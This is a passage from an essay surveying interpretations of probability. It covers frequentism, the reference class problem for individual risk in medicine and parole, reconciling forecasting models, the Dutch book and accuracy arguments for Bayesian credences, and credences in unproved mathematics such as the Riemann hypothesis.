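A fair coin could land heads on every toss forever, and that series is no less likely than any other particular series. Replying that an endless run of heads has probability zero is circular, because it uses the concept of probability that the series was supposed to define.

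Hájek also points out that the limit depends on the order of the results. He imagines someone tossing a coin on a train that shuttles back and forth. In order of time, the results repeat the pattern heads, heads, tails, so the share of heads approaches 2/3. In order of position along the track, from west to east, heads and tails alternate, so the share approaches 1/2. A sequence with infinitely many heads and infinitely many tails can be rearranged to give any limit.

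Vervoort (2026), in *A unified interpretation of probability*, defends von Mises against both objections. He replies to the first that the results count in the order in which the experiment produces them. On infinity, he replies that physicists accept many idealisations that nobody can carry out. Textbooks, for example, define the electric field at a point by the force that would act on a tiny charge placed there. The comparison is limited, because the laws of electromagnetism determine what that force would be, whereas no law determines how an endless series of fair tosses would go.

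Vervoort's better reply is to define probability without an infinite sequence of trials. An outcome has a probability, to within a chosen margin, if its frequency stays within that margin of a fixed number as trials accumulate under the same conditions. The margin typically shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of trials, to about 0.01 after 10,000 throws. Reordering the trials then doesn't matter, because a finite run contains the same share of heads in any order.

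Frequentists must also say what counts as "the same conditions". The physicist D. M. Appleby, in *Probabilities Are Single-Case, or Nothing*, argues that they expect a coin's record to continue only because they assume that the probability of heads stays the same from toss to toss. That probability can stay the same only if each toss has one, which is the single-case probability that frequentists reject. Vervoort can answer that the set-up stays the same, not the probability. But he counts conditions as identical insofar as a stable distribution emerges from them, which comes close to making it true by definition that identical conditions produce stable frequencies.

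Neyman's position avoids most of these problems. In 1937 he used Kolmogorov's mathematics to define a probability as the share of a defined set that has a given property, rather than as a limit, so Hájek's infinite series play no part in the definition. He treated it as an empirical finding that well-run random experiments produce matching frequencies, and noted that an ordinary coin, carelessly tossed, probably won't. The conclusion about constants still holds, because a constant has the same value throughout the set. But it then depends on a decision to calculate probabilities only over random experiments, and Neyman called the choice between theories of probability partly a matter of personal taste.

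### What the 2026 paper unifies

Vervoort uses his definition to account for rival interpretations, including some Bayesian ones. For him, a probability belongs to a whole set-up, which for a die includes the hand that throws it and the means of observing it. Suppose Alice has a high-speed camera and sees the die just before it comes to rest. She gives a six a probability of 0 or 1, while everyone else gives it 1/6. Vervoort says she is running a different experiment, which a robot could repeat while counting the results, whereas a Bayesian would say she knows more. Lee explained the covered coin similarly, but in terms of what one takes as given rather than which experiment one runs.

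He then reworks an example from the physicist E. T. Jaynes, a prominent Bayesian. Ten machines each make one defective widget in six, and an eleventh makes one in three. Someone picks one machine's box of widgets at random, draws a widget, and finds it defective. Bayes' theorem gives a probability of 1/6 that the box came from the bad machine. Jaynes treats this as the probability of a hypothesis, but it is also a frequency, because if a robot drew boxes and widgets all day, about one in six of its defective widgets would come from the bad machine.

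This translation works because the hypothesis is a possible result of a draw, as it was for the bag of fair and two-headed coins. It does not cover the disputed cases. Vervoort argues that "Newton's theory is right" has no scientific probability because it is not a possible outcome of a random experiment, and he says the same of a dictator starting a world war. He even regards the probability that one particular atom will decay in the next hour as a metaphor whose only empirical content is the frequency of decay among many such atoms. He conjectures that every coherent Bayesian account can be translated into frequencies, though he has checked only a selection of examples.

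He does allow that, if everything consists of physical parts, an all-knowing experimenter might be able to find repeatable conditions for any event, including Alice's saying hello to Bob this afternoon. Philosophers might then speak of such an event's probability in principle, but nobody could assign it a number.

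## The probability of an outcome for one individual

Doctors, insurers and parole boards give probabilities for single people every day, although von Mises thought such numbers were meaningless. Suppose a doctor tells a patient that she has a 10% chance of a stroke in the next five years. After five years it will be clear whether she had one, but nobody can observe the 10% itself. If she stays well, that is consistent with a risk of 1%, 10% or 40%. The doctor took the number from a group of people who resemble her, 10% of whom had strokes, and the dispute is about how, if at all, that rate applies to her.

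### One person, several groups

Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, discuss a puzzle about Alfred, a Canadian former Boy Scout who went to a rodeo. Of everyone there, 99% got in without paying, but the figure was only 10% among former Boy Scouts and 33% among Canadians. How likely is it that Alfred didn't pay?

The reference class problem is that each group gives a different answer, and the figures don't determine which group to use. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended the narrowest group with reliable figures. But Alfred was the only Canadian former Boy Scout at the rodeo, so there are no figures for his narrowest group apart from his own unknown case. The Scouts and the Canadians are both narrower groups than the whole crowd, but neither contains the other, so Reichenbach's rule doesn't settle whether to use 10% or 33%.

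The figures can all be true at once because they are rates in different groups, but an organiser deciding whether to ask Alfred for the ticket money still needs one number for Alfred.

Some choices of group are plainly bad. The historian John Hope Franklin recalled that a white woman at his Washington club handed him her coat check and ordered him to fetch her coat. Most of the club's attendants were Black and few of its members were, so the statistics might have supported a guess based on race alone. But all the attendants wore uniforms, and she could see that Franklin was not wearing one.

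Often the extra information is relevant but there are no statistics on it. Burri (2022), in *Conceptualising morally permissible risk imposition without quantified individual risks*, imagines a country where dog walking leads to one serious accident per million hours. The owner of a particular pit bull can't simply adopt this figure, because he knows things about his dog and himself that affect the risk but aren't in the statistics. Burri concludes that moral rules about risky activities shouldn't depend on the size of one person's own risk, because a conscientious person usually can't work it out.

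Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that versions of the classical, logical, propensity and subjectivist interpretations face the same problem as frequentism. Even if Alfred has a physical tendency to pay, for example, someone still has to say which of his features it depends on. For degrees of belief, Hájek poses a dilemma, which Devanesan (2023) restates in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*. If any credences are allowed so long as they obey the rules of probability, the problem disappears, but only because the theory no longer provides any guidance. Someone could be 99% confident that the sun will explode tomorrow, provided they were 1% confident that it won't. If credences must instead fit the evidence, the believer has to weigh the same three rates for Alfred as the frequentist does.

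### When a rate becomes a probability

Even with a single reference class, the group's rate does not by itself give the probability for one member. Dawid discusses a 2013 study that scanned offenders' brains while they did a simple task. Of those with low activity in one region of the brain, 52% were rearrested within four years, compared with 31% of those with high activity. Dawid asks whether another prisoner with low activity, on his release, has a 52% risk of rearrest. Later analyses found that the scans improved predictions much less than the study had suggested, but the question would remain even if the figures were perfect.

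Angelina Jolie wrote in 2013 that her doctors had estimated her risk of breast cancer at 87%. Dawid traces the figure to the website of a testing company, which gave it as the upper end of the range of risk by age 70 for people with a mutation in either of two genes. The figure was a rate in a group, and Jolie wrote that the risk differs from woman to woman.

Some forensic psychologists have tried to allow for the gap between group and individual risk by giving the individual's risk a very wide margin of error. They illustrated this with a card game in which a player wins unless the card is a diamond, which gives him a 75% chance of winning. They calculated a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 76% for 10,000 deals, and 12% to 99% for a single deal. Dawid calls this a misuse of the method. The player's success rate on one deal will be either 0 or 100%, so an interval of 12% to 99% does not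 usefully describe it.

Philip Stark argues in his lecture notes, *P-values, Probability, Priors, Rabbits, Quantifauxcation, and Cargo-Cult Statistics*, that "rates are not probabilities". He illustrates the difference with two questions. If one of 100 people in a group will die next year, is there a 1% chance that it is you? If one of the 100 is named Philip, is there a 1% chance that it is you? The second question sounds absurd, though the rate is the same. *Pay No Attention to the Model Behind the Curtain* (Stark, 2022) criticizes the wider habit of making up numbers with models.

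If someone wrote the 100 names on slips of paper and drew one from a hat, the probability of drawing Philip would be 1% on almost any interpretation. But a person asking about their own outcome wasn't selected this way, so perhaps a rate becomes a probability only when there is a random selection.

But the two questions also differ in what you know, since you know your own name but not the date of your death. Suppose a receptionist knows that one of the day's 100 patients is named Philip, and she hears somebody come in. A credence of 1% that it is Philip seems sensible, although nobody chose the next arrival at random. A random draw wouldn't always be enough, either. If she drew a patient's file at random and noticed that it belonged to a woman, 1% would no longer be right. A random draw is useful because it ensures that nothing she knows beforehand favours one patient over another. Without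 one, she has to judge that herself, and she may be wrong (Philip may always come first thing in the morning). A frequentist who counts only random experiments will say that her 1% isn't a probability. A Bayesian will accept it but should still hesitate over the death question, because you know your age and illnesses, which distinguish you from the other 99.

Dawid states both requirements more exactly. A frequentist may apply a group's rate to one member if all the cases are repeated trials under identical conditions, which is hard to achieve with people. A Bayesian needs only exchangeability, meaning that her probabilities don't depend on the order of the cases. She may know that some students are brighter than others, but if she can't tell which, she can still treat them as exchangeable. Once she learns that one student, Karl, is bright, the group's failure rate is no longer her probability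 that he will fail.

Exchangeability doesn't remove the reference class problem, however. Suppose Karl has failed 10% of his other exams, and 40% of the other students failed Statistics. A Bayesian who treats the exams as exchangeable and the students as exchangeable could reasonably use either figure as the probability that Karl will fail Statistics, if it were the only one she had. Given both, she has to combine them. Dawid says this is possible in principle but requires advanced mathematics and is very hard to carry out.

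Dawid sees little evidence that, as we add more information about a person, the rate among people who match him settles at some value, his "deep" risk. Such evidence would be hard to gather, because the matching group shrinks until only the person himself is left. Even for a coin toss, enough detail about the thumb, the coin and the air might make the outcome predictable, and the deep probability would then be 0 or 1. Dawid has some sympathy with calling that conclusion a "category error", since nobody meant the information to be that deep, but he admits that this leaves it vague how deep it should be.

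### A patient's risk as a degree of belief

Fuller (2020), in *Epidemiological Evidence*, asks what doctors mean by "the patient's risk". One of his examples is a chart that helps patients decide whether to take a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol. Among 100 people at low risk, 3 will have a heart attack within ten years without the drug and 2 will have one with it. Doctors describe this as lowering the patient's risk from 3% to 2%. Fuller argues that they can't be talking about their own beliefs, because the drug is meant to change something in the patient. They can't be talking about the frequency in the group either, because a doctor can lower one patient's risk without treating everyone else. The best remaining candidate is a propensity, a physical tendency of this patient to have a heart attack.

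Fuller thinks that this is a poor basis for medicine. Heart attacks usually happen when a fatty plaque in an artery ruptures and a clot forms, and it isn't clear that this process involves any real chance. If it doesn't, each patient's propensity is 0 or 100%, and 3% is wrong for all of them. Trials also don't measure propensities directly. We could examine a 100-sided die and learn that it has a 3% tendency to land on grey. A trial is more like counting the grey balls in an urn, which doesn't show whether a particular ball is grey.

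Fuller proposes that we read the 3% as a credence, meaning how confident a doctor ought to be that this patient will have a heart attack without the drug, if the studies are the doctor's only evidence. A credence isn't an estimate of a hidden tendency, so it can't be wrong in the way such an estimate can. The doctor can still decide about treatment by comparing the 3% credence without the drug to a 2% credence with it. Fuller admits that part of the problem remains, because the credence reflects facts about the population and not facts particular to the patient.

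Devanesan replies that this remaining part is the real problem. If the patient also has diabetes, smokes, or is an athlete, she belongs to other groups with other rates, and calling each rate a credence doesn't tell the doctor which to believe. The problem is worse with two drugs, because a doctor may know what each does alone but not whether their effects add up, cancel out or become harmful in combination. If nobody knows, Devanesan says, there is no rational credence to adopt. He also objects that Fuller relies on clinical judgment to fill the gap without explaining what it consists of.

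Devanesan seems right that Fuller hasn't solved the reference class problem, though Fuller more or less says so. Fuller has explained what the number means, but not how to choose it. Devanesan thinks credences should track the patient's propensities, which doctors should infer from models of what causes the disease. This view faces Fuller's worry that clinical propensities may not exist. It is also hard to accept that there is no rational credence for the patient on two drugs, since her doctor still has to decide whether to prescribe them. It may be more accurate to say that the evidence supports a range of credences.

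### Starting with the individual

Dawid also works in the opposite direction. He starts with a forecaster who has a probability for every individual, from whatever source, and asks what we can learn about those probabilities from the outcomes. A rain forecaster should be calibrated overall, and also within any set of days picked out using the forecaster's own information, such as Tuesdays that follow two wet days. Dawid showed that if two forecasters use the same information and both pass every test of this kind, the difference between their forecasts must shrink towards zero as the days go by. The frequencies therefore come close to fixing the individual probabilities without anyone having to choose a reference class.

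But they do so only in the limit. A forecaster could change her numbers for any finite set of days and still pass in the long run, so the result doesn't give a definite value for any particular day or person. Also, no general method is certain to produce such forecasts however the future turns out.

The probability also depends on what the forecaster knows. Suppose one forecaster knows only when it rained in the past, and another also knows the wind and the temperature. On the days when the first says 40%, the second might say 10% half the time and 70% the other half, which averages 40%. Someone with complete information about a fully determined world would always say 0% or 100%, but 40% would still be the right forecast for someone who knew only the past rain. So a believer in determinism can use probabilities between 0% and 100% without contradiction.

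Dawid considers how to assess the risk that a prisoner he calls Cain, who is up for parole, will be violent. He would consider everything he knew about Cain and about other prisoners, then state the odds at which he would bet. The parole board can compare his past forecasts with what happened, and if they have done well, it can have some limited confidence in his number for Cain. Nobody knows the true risks, and Dawid writes that "there are no such things!", so the board can't compare his number with Cain's true risk.

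He adds that it may be better to ignore some information. Forecasts that use every detail of a prisoner's life are hard to make reliable, so a law might list a few characteristics to consider, and a prisoner could appeal if the list omitted something important about him. The board's number would then be less specific, but the board would have better reason to trust it.

### Forecasts that no data can tell apart

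Suppose it is already settled which half of a group of patients will survive for five years, but nothing in their files helps predict who they are. The true probabilities are then all 0 or 1. A program that gives every patient a probability of 1/2 is wrong about each of them, yet no record of outcomes could show the error. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) bases a standard for forecasts on this idea.

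In this test, a computer generates a made-up outcome for each patient by tossing a coin weighted by the program's forecast. A tester gets a patient's file with either the real outcome or the made-up one, and accepts or rejects it. The program meets the standard if every tester in some chosen class accepts real and made-up files at rates that differ by at most a small margin. Suppose half the patients smoke, 80% of the smokers die, and the program gives everyone a 1/2 chance of dying. A tester who accepts only the files of smokers who died accepts 40% of the real files but only 25% of the made-up ones, so the program fails.

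Dwork and colleagues imagine a medical board as the tester and give it four levels of access. At the first, the board sees only patients' files and outcomes. At the second, it also sees the program's forecasts for those patients. At the third, it can request forecasts for other patients, and at the fourth, it can read the program's code. Passing at the second level is roughly equivalent to being calibrated within each of many subgroups, and fairly simple programs can do it. At the third and fourth levels, on plausible assumptions, a program may have to be far more complex than its testers to pass. Dwork and colleagues take this as a scientific argument for letting auditors query the programs that courts use to predict risk, instead of showing them only past forecasts.

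A forecast can meet this standard without matching anything inside the patient. Whether it meets the standard also depends on who tests it, since a more capable tester may find a pattern that the others missed. Two programs can be calibrated within the same subgroups and still give the same patient very different probabilities.

### Reconciling two models

A hospital might then have two equally accurate models that recommend opposite treatments for many of its patients. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) shows that people who accept the same data can always resolve such a disagreement.

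Suppose two models predict whether patients will have to return to hospital. One gives each of 1,000 patients a probability of 0.3, and the other gives each of them 0.5. We can't check either probability for a single patient, but we can count how many of the 1,000 return. The first model predicts about 300 returns and the second about 500. Chance typically moves such a count by about 16, so a count of 480 would be unsurprising if the second model were right, but it is 180 more than the first model predicts.

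The remedy is to add the error in the rate, 0.48 − 0.30 = 0.18, to the first model's forecast for each of these patients, which raises it to 0.48. Before the correction, the 480 patients who returned each contributed 0.7² = 0.49 to the Brier score and the other 520 each contributed 0.3² = 0.09, for an average of 0.282. The correction lowers this average to 0.250, a reduction of 0.18², or about 0.032. In general, such a correction reduces the score over all patients by the square of the correction multiplied by the group's share of all patients. The models now differ by only 0.02, so if their users had agreed to ignore differences below 0.05, they have no disagreement left to resolve about these patients.

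Real models give different people different forecasts, so the procedure first collects everyone for whom the two models' forecasts differ by more than the tolerance. It splits these people into two groups according to which model's forecast is higher. Within each group, the models' average forecasts differ by more than the tolerance, so the observed rate must be more than half the tolerance away from at least one of them. The procedure corrects the model with the largest error, weighted by group size, and then looks for disagreements again. Each correction lowers one model's Brier score, which can't fall below zero, so the procedure must eventually stop, and it stops only when the models agree about nearly everyone.

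The data must be new to both models, but not very many are needed. Roth and Tolbert estimate that for two fairly accurate models, however complicated, about 34,000 records and 800 rounds of correction would bring their forecasts within 0.05 of each other for 95% of people. They therefore distinguish the reference class problem for one individual from the problem "at scale", for thousands of forecasts at once, because data can be used to resolve a disagreement about many people.

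Roth and colleagues emphasise that the procedure guarantees agreement but not truth. The probability of rain might be 1/2 every day, or God might have chosen the wet days at random before the start of time, making each day's probability 0 or 1. No record of the weather could distinguish the two. Likewise, the agreed probability of 0.48 would fit the case where 480 patients were certain to return and 520 were certain not to.

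The agreed number can also change when someone proposes a third model. Suppose it divides the 1,000 patients into 500 who live alone, with a forecast of 0.8, and 500 who don't, with a forecast of 0.16. If 400 of the first group and 80 of the second returned, the third model's forecasts match the return rates in both groups. The two models that had agreed on 0.48 must then be revised, because they were right about the average but missed a difference between the groups that matters to the patients.

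Roth and colleagues also consider a man named Kasey, who belongs to the 1% of people about whom two reconciled models still disagree. The models' agreement about everyone else doesn't help him. Roth and colleagues reply that people like Kasey are few enough for an institution to refer them to a panel of experts, or to use whichever forecast is more favourable to them. More data would shrink the 1%, but Roth and Tolbert acknowledge that it can't remove the reference class problem for a single person.

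## The belief view: probabilities of hidden facts, constants and theorems

If a probability measures how confident someone is, or ought to be, in a claim, then the claim only has to be true or false and the person unsure which. Nothing needs to repeat or vary. The covered coin, the laboratory's quantity and Newton's theory of gravity all qualify. A physicist who gives a 95% probability that the quantity lies between 48.1 and 55.9 is stating how confident she is that a fixed quantity is in that range, given the readings and what she believed before taking them.

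Bayesians disagree about how far the evidence determines a probability. Subjective Bayesians such as de Finetti allow any prior that obeys the rules of probability, so two physicists with the same readings may reach different probabilities. Objective Bayesians such as Jaynes hold that each body of evidence supports exactly one probability for a given claim.

The philosopher John Norton, in *Challenges to Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, objects that the belief view changes the subject. Someone who asks whether the motion of the galaxies is good evidence for the eventual heat death of the universe wants to know about galaxies. The belief view replaces that question with one about how people distribute their confidence, and often then with one about how they would bet.

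Appleby replies to the objection that the belief view reduces probability to psychology. Suppose Alice buys one of a million lottery tickets and wins. Although she won, she could not reasonably have expected to, even if she felt certain that she would. This judgement applies a standard to her expectations rather than describing her state of mind. In the same way, the physicist's 95% can be a claim about what anyone could reasonably expect given the readings.

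This reply works for Bayesians whose standard for reasonable belief goes beyond the rules of probability. It is much weaker for those who accept every consistent prior because, as Hájek objected, their theory gives no guidance on what to expect. In *Why Not Bayes*, Norton says the objective Bayesians' project is the closest to his own, but he thinks their rules for choosing the one correct prior are arbitrary.

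Either kind of Bayesian also has to explain why confidence should obey the rules of probability, since feelings of confidence don't do so automatically. There are two main arguments that it should.

### The betting argument

Frank Ramsey mentioned the first argument in passing in 1926, and de Finetti developed it in 1937. Suppose one ticket pays $1 if it rains tomorrow and another pays $1 if it doesn't. Someone who is 60% confident of rain and 60% confident of no rain pays $0.60 for each ticket. She spends $1.20 and collects $1, so she loses $0.20 whether or not it rains. If she were 40% confident of each, a bookmaker would instead buy both tickets from her for $0.80, and she would have to pay out $1. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book.

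The bookmaker can use the same trick if she breaks the addition rule for any two events that can't both happen. Say she is 30% confident that the red car will win a race, 30% confident that the blue car will, and only 50% confident that one of the two will. The bookmaker sells her the separate tickets for 0.60 in total and buys the "red or blue" ticket from her for 0.50. Whichever car wins, the payouts cancel and she loses 0.10.

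The full argument has four steps. *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) calls the second the Package Principle.

1. Someone with credence p in a claim should regard p dollars as a fair price, to buy or to sell, for a ticket that pays a dollar if the claim is true.
2. If two tickets are each fair at their own prices, the pair is fair at the sum of those prices.
3. If her credences break the rules of probability, some set of tickets that she regards as fair will lose her money however things turn out. If they obey the rules, no finite set will.
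4. Credences that make a sure loss look fair are irrational.

Step 3 is a theorem. Its second half matters because people would have little reason to obey the rules if obeying them did not prevent sure losses.

The fourth step looks weak if it is about money, since she can refuse to bet or never meet a clever bookmaker. Hájek adds that a benevolent bookmaker could buy both rain tickets from her at 0.60 each, guaranteeing her a gain of 0.20, so her credences could equally seem to be an advantage. His answer is that people should accept bets that are better than fair as well as fair ones. Someone who is 50% confident of rain would then also gladly sell both tickets at 0.60. People who obey the rules can therefore get the sure gains too, but only people who break them would consider bets fair that together guarantee a loss.

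According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, Ramsey and de Finetti both saw the fault as a kind of inconsistency. On this reading, the loss is only a symptom of her valuing the two rain tickets at $1.20 when together they are worth exactly $1.

But she has done so only if the Package Principle holds. If she priced each ticket at 0.60 but the pair at a dollar, no bookmaker could exploit her with them. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz points out that bets can interfere with each other. Someone who has bet a large sum that she will buy no more bets today has a good reason to refuse the next one, whatever her credence. Having the first ticket might also change what the second is worth to her, as owning a left shoe changes the value of the right one. For small sums it is hard to see why it would. Still, the argument assumes that prices add up, and someone who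 doubts that credences must add up may doubt that too.

Norton mainly objects to the first step, which assumes that confidence comes as a single number and that betting reveals it. He says an enlightened Buddhist without material desires would accept no bets but would still have beliefs. He grants that the argument works where people really must put prices on their uncertainty, as in casinos, insurance and the trade in fuel contracts. In one of his examples, a bookmaker takes bets on whether a newly discovered illness is viral or bacterial. The answer is already fixed, but the bookmaker's credences should still obey the rules to avoid a sure loss. So even Norton's restricted version of the argument supports assigning probabilities to a hidden fact.

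### The accuracy argument and known chances

The second argument appeals to accuracy instead of money. The ideal credence is 1 in a true claim and 0 in a false one, and a scoring rule measures how far a person's credences fall short of that ideal. Under the Brier score, credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain receive a penalty of 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52, whether or not it rains. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 receive a penalty of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50, so they are more accurate in either case.

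The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) gives the general theorem. Under any continuous, strictly proper score, such as the Brier score, for any credences that break the rules of probability there are others that obey them and score better in every possible case. No credences beat ones that obey the rules in this way. If it is irrational to keep credences when others are certain to be more accurate, then credences should obey the rules of probability.

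The added premise fails in some odd cases. Suppose a mind-reader controls whether some claim is true, and makes it true if you hold credence 0.8 in it and 0.1 in its denial. If you hold any other credences, she makes them very inaccurate. You are then more accurate if you break the rules of probability, since 0.8 and 0.1 don't sum to 1. Some philosophers accept that the argument covers only cases in which a person's credences don't affect the facts, which still include most of science.

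The choice of score is a more serious problem. In *Circularity in the Scoring Rule Vindication of Probabilities*, Norton replaces the squared errors of the Brier score with other powers. Suppose someone has no reason to favour any of the five horses in a race. With squared errors, the total error is 0.80 for a credence of 1/5 in each horse and 0.89 for a credence of 1/3 in each. With cubed errors, the totals are 0.54 and 0.44, so the credences that add up to 5/3 do better whichever horse wins. Norton finds that when there are more than two possibilities, even an exponent of 2.01 or 1.99 makes the result fail.

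The cubed score isn't strictly proper, and defenders have a reason to reject it. If a machine picks one of five balls, each with a known chance of 1/5, saying 1/3 for every ball gets the best expected cubed score, which looks absurd. The philosopher James Joyce generalised this in 2009. He argued that any probability function is the only rational response to some possible evidence, so an acceptable score should never give an alternative a better expected result, calculated from that function's own probabilities. Hannes Leitgeb and Richard Pettigrew asked in 2010 why only probability functions deserve this protection. The known chances are a good answer for the machine, but where chances are unknown, the protection is harder to justify without already believing that credences should be probabilities.

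Norton goes further and calls every such proof circular, because the premises of a valid argument must be at least as strong as its conclusion. But this is true of all valid arguments, and people learn from some of them. A proof can persuade doubters if they find its premises easier to accept than its conclusion, but they probably won't find the premise of strict propriety much easier.

The machine example relies on what David Lewis called the Principal Principle in 1980. Roughly, if you know the chance of an event and have no information about how it turned out, your credence should equal that chance. If you know the chance of rain tomorrow is 76%, you should be 76% confident of rain.

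The principle settles a case where considering accuracy alone gives the wrong answer. Suppose someone knows that a trick coin has a 0.7 chance of heads, and has credence 0.7 in heads but 0.6 in tails. Credences of 0.55 and 0.45 have a better Brier score however the coin lands. But every pair that is certain to score better than hers gives heads a credence other than 0.7, so considering accuracy alone seems to lead her away from her evidence. The sensible repair is 0.7 and 0.3, which is more accurate than her original credences if the coin lands heads and less accurate if it lands tails. The chances support this repair, because weighting the two outcomes by 0.7 and 0.3 gives it an expected Brier score of 0.42, compared with 0.465 for 0.55 and 0.45, and 0.51 for her original credences (lower is better).

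When the chance is unknown, a more general rule from the philosopher Jenann Ismael is to average the possible chances, weighted by your credence in each. For the covered coin, this is the same averaging of 1 and 0 that Lee used. Someone who holds the belief view can therefore accept the frequentist's point that nothing about the coin remains random, and still give a probability of 50%.

Lewis himself pointed out a problem with his principle. On his account, chances depend on the whole pattern of events, including future ones. A theory of chance may then give a 10% chance to a future in which a different theory of chance is correct. Under the principle, someone who assumes the first theory is true should be only 90% confident that it is true, when they should be certain. Philosophers have proposed weaker principles to avoid this, but some versions of Lewis's account conflict even with those.

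### Le Cam's three questions

The statistician Lucien Le Cam objected in the 1970s that Bayesians use the same type of number for very different kinds of uncertainty. His examples were whether the Greek mathematician Eudoxus had bigger feet than Euclid, how a fair coin will fall, and the value of a remote digit of π. A Bayesian might assign probability 1/2 to Eudoxus having bigger feet, to the coin landing heads, and to the digit being even. But the facts about the feet are lost, the coin hasn't fallen yet, and arithmetic determines the digit.

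Daniel Ellsberg's urns, which Norton discusses, show part of the difference. One urn contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and another contains 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. By symmetry, someone drawing from either urn should be as willing to bet on red as on black, which suggests a credence of 0.5 in red for both urns. Yet Ellsberg thought most people would rather bet on the urn whose mixture they know.

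A Bayesian can answer that a single credence isn't meant to describe a person's whole state of mind. Suppose she treats every mixture in the unknown urn as equally likely, draws a red ball and puts it back. Her credence that the next ball will be red rises to 0.67, while for the known urn it stays at 0.5. Le Cam's questions also differ in how her credences respond to new information. A pair of Euclid's sandals would change her answer about his feet, and a long enough computation would determine the digit, but she can't learn more about how a coin she knows to be fair will land until someone tosses it.

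That seems a good answer to Le Cam's charge, but it doesn't account for Ellsberg's preference, because both urns still get 0.5 for a single draw. A Bayesian has to either call the preference a mistake or represent the unknown urn by a range of probabilities. The feet are also a problem for anyone who defines credences by bets, because nobody could ever settle a bet on them.

### Evidence that no probability fits

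Norton argues that evidence is sometimes too thin to support any probability. In an example from von Mises, a goblet holds wine and water, and all anyone knows is that the ratio of wine to water lies between 1/2 and 2. If all values of this ratio are equally likely, the probability that there is more water than wine is 1/3, because the part from 1/2 to 1 is a third of the range. But the ratio of water to wine also lies between 1/2 and 2, and treating its values as equally likely gives a probability of 2/3.

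Most people blame the wine-water paradox on the rule that cases should get equal probabilities when nothing distinguishes them. Norton keeps a version of the rule and drops the assumption that degrees of support add up as probabilities do. He says that if you know nothing about a claim, you know nothing about its denial either, so the two have equal support. He concludes that complete neutrality gives equal support to every claim that is neither certain nor impossible. On his view, "more wine than water" and "more than one and a half times as much wine as water" are equally supported.

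A bookmaker could exploit someone who turned this state into bets. He could divide the possible ratios into three ranges and offer her even odds on each. If she bet a dollar on each range, she would win one bet and lose two. Norton replies that she shouldn't bet this way, and that if she did, her mistake would be in the betting, not in her view of the evidence.

His best support comes from cases where assigning probabilities seems to produce knowledge without evidence. Peter van Inwagen asked why there is anything at all, and argued that only one possible world is empty while infinitely many contain something, so if each possible world is equally likely, the probability that nothing exists is zero. It is hard to believe that anyone could learn this by counting possible worlds.

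The drawback of neutrality is that it barely distinguishes between claims. It gives "The ratio is between 1.999 and 2" exactly as much support as its denial, which few people would accept about a goblet in front of them. Norton would reply that these people know something about goblets. A Bayesian can then ask how often anyone is as ignorant as Norton's argument requires.

His other case, in *Infinite Lottery Machines*, involves no ignorance about the set-up. A machine picks one of the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on without end, favouring none of them. If every number has the same positive probability, enough of them will add up to more than 1. If every number has probability zero, the infinite sum is zero instead of 1. De Finetti accepted the zeros and gave up the rule for adding infinitely many probabilities, while others have proposed infinitely small probabilities.

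Norton thinks neither is enough. If the machine has no bias, swapping the labels on its outcomes should not change the chances. We can divide the numbers into four groups by starting at 1, 2, 3 or 4 and counting up in fours, so that the first group is 1, 5, 9 and so on. We can pair off the members of any two groups and swap their labels, so all four groups have the same chance. We can also pair off the first group with the other three combined, since both sets are infinite, so the first group must have the same chance as those three together, which is three times its own. Its chance must therefore be zero, and so must the chance of each other group, but the four chances should add up to 1. This argument adds only finitely many chances.

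Jaynes would have rejected the question, because he held that an infinite set has no probabilities until someone specifies how it is built up from finite ones. Among the first million numbers, a quarter belong to the first group, and the share stays about a quarter as the list gets longer. Norton answers that this favours one numbering over the others, and that some cosmologists deal with infinitely many "pocket universes" that have no natural order. Parker's *Comparative infinite lottery logic* (2020) proposes ranking sets of tickets as more or less likely without giving each set a probability.

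Nobody knows how to build an infinite lottery machine, and a Bayesian can reject the demand that every relabelling of an infinite set should preserve the chances. The demand does much less harm with a roulette wheel, where no group of pockets can swap labels with a larger one. But anyone who claims that all uncertainty is probabilistic has to explain what is wrong with the lottery. The problem doesn't affect probabilities for the covered coin or the laboratory's constant.

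### Unproved mathematics

The belief view has the most trouble with mathematics, although mathematical claims seem to meet its only requirement. The digit of π in some position far beyond any that people have computed is either a 7 or not, and nobody knows which. About a tenth of the known digits are 7s, so 10% seems a sensible credence.

The rules of probability give probability 1 to whatever must be true, and in the strongest version this includes all of mathematics. Under that version, your credence that the thousandth decimal of π is a 7 must be 1 if it is a 7 and 0 if it isn't. Neyman gave the same answer, and the Bayesian's own rules now seem to require it. Philosophers use the term logical omniscience for the demand that a rational person be certain of every logical truth, however hard it is to prove.

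By both arguments for the rules, a credence of 0.10 is a mistake if the digit is a 7. If she sells a ticket on it for 0.10, she is bound to lose 0.90. By the accuracy argument, a credence of 1 would have been better in every possible case, since there is only one. But she can't correct her credence on these grounds without knowing the digit, and a bookmaker can't plan the bet without knowing it either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that no procedure can decide in general whether a sentence is a logical truth. It adds that someone with no idea about such a sentence seems more reasonable with a credence of 0.5 than with complete confidence, even if the sentence is true.

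People have long held credences of this sort about the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. It says that certain points, called zeros, all lie on one line. Computers have checked more than ten trillion zeros without finding an exception. J. E. Littlewood, who worked on the problem, believed the hypothesis was false, and he had reason to distrust numerical evidence. In 1914 he proved that a well-known estimate of the number of primes, which was too high in every case anyone had checked, must sometimes be too low.

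In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities, whose software checks every step of a proof, certified a proof of the hypothesis. The hypothesis was therefore always a necessary truth, and the rules of probability never permitted any credence in it other than 1. A mathematician who was 90% confident in 2025 broke those rules, while a crank who was certain because of a dream did not. Any theory of reasonable belief should nevertheless count the mathematician as more reasonable than the crank.

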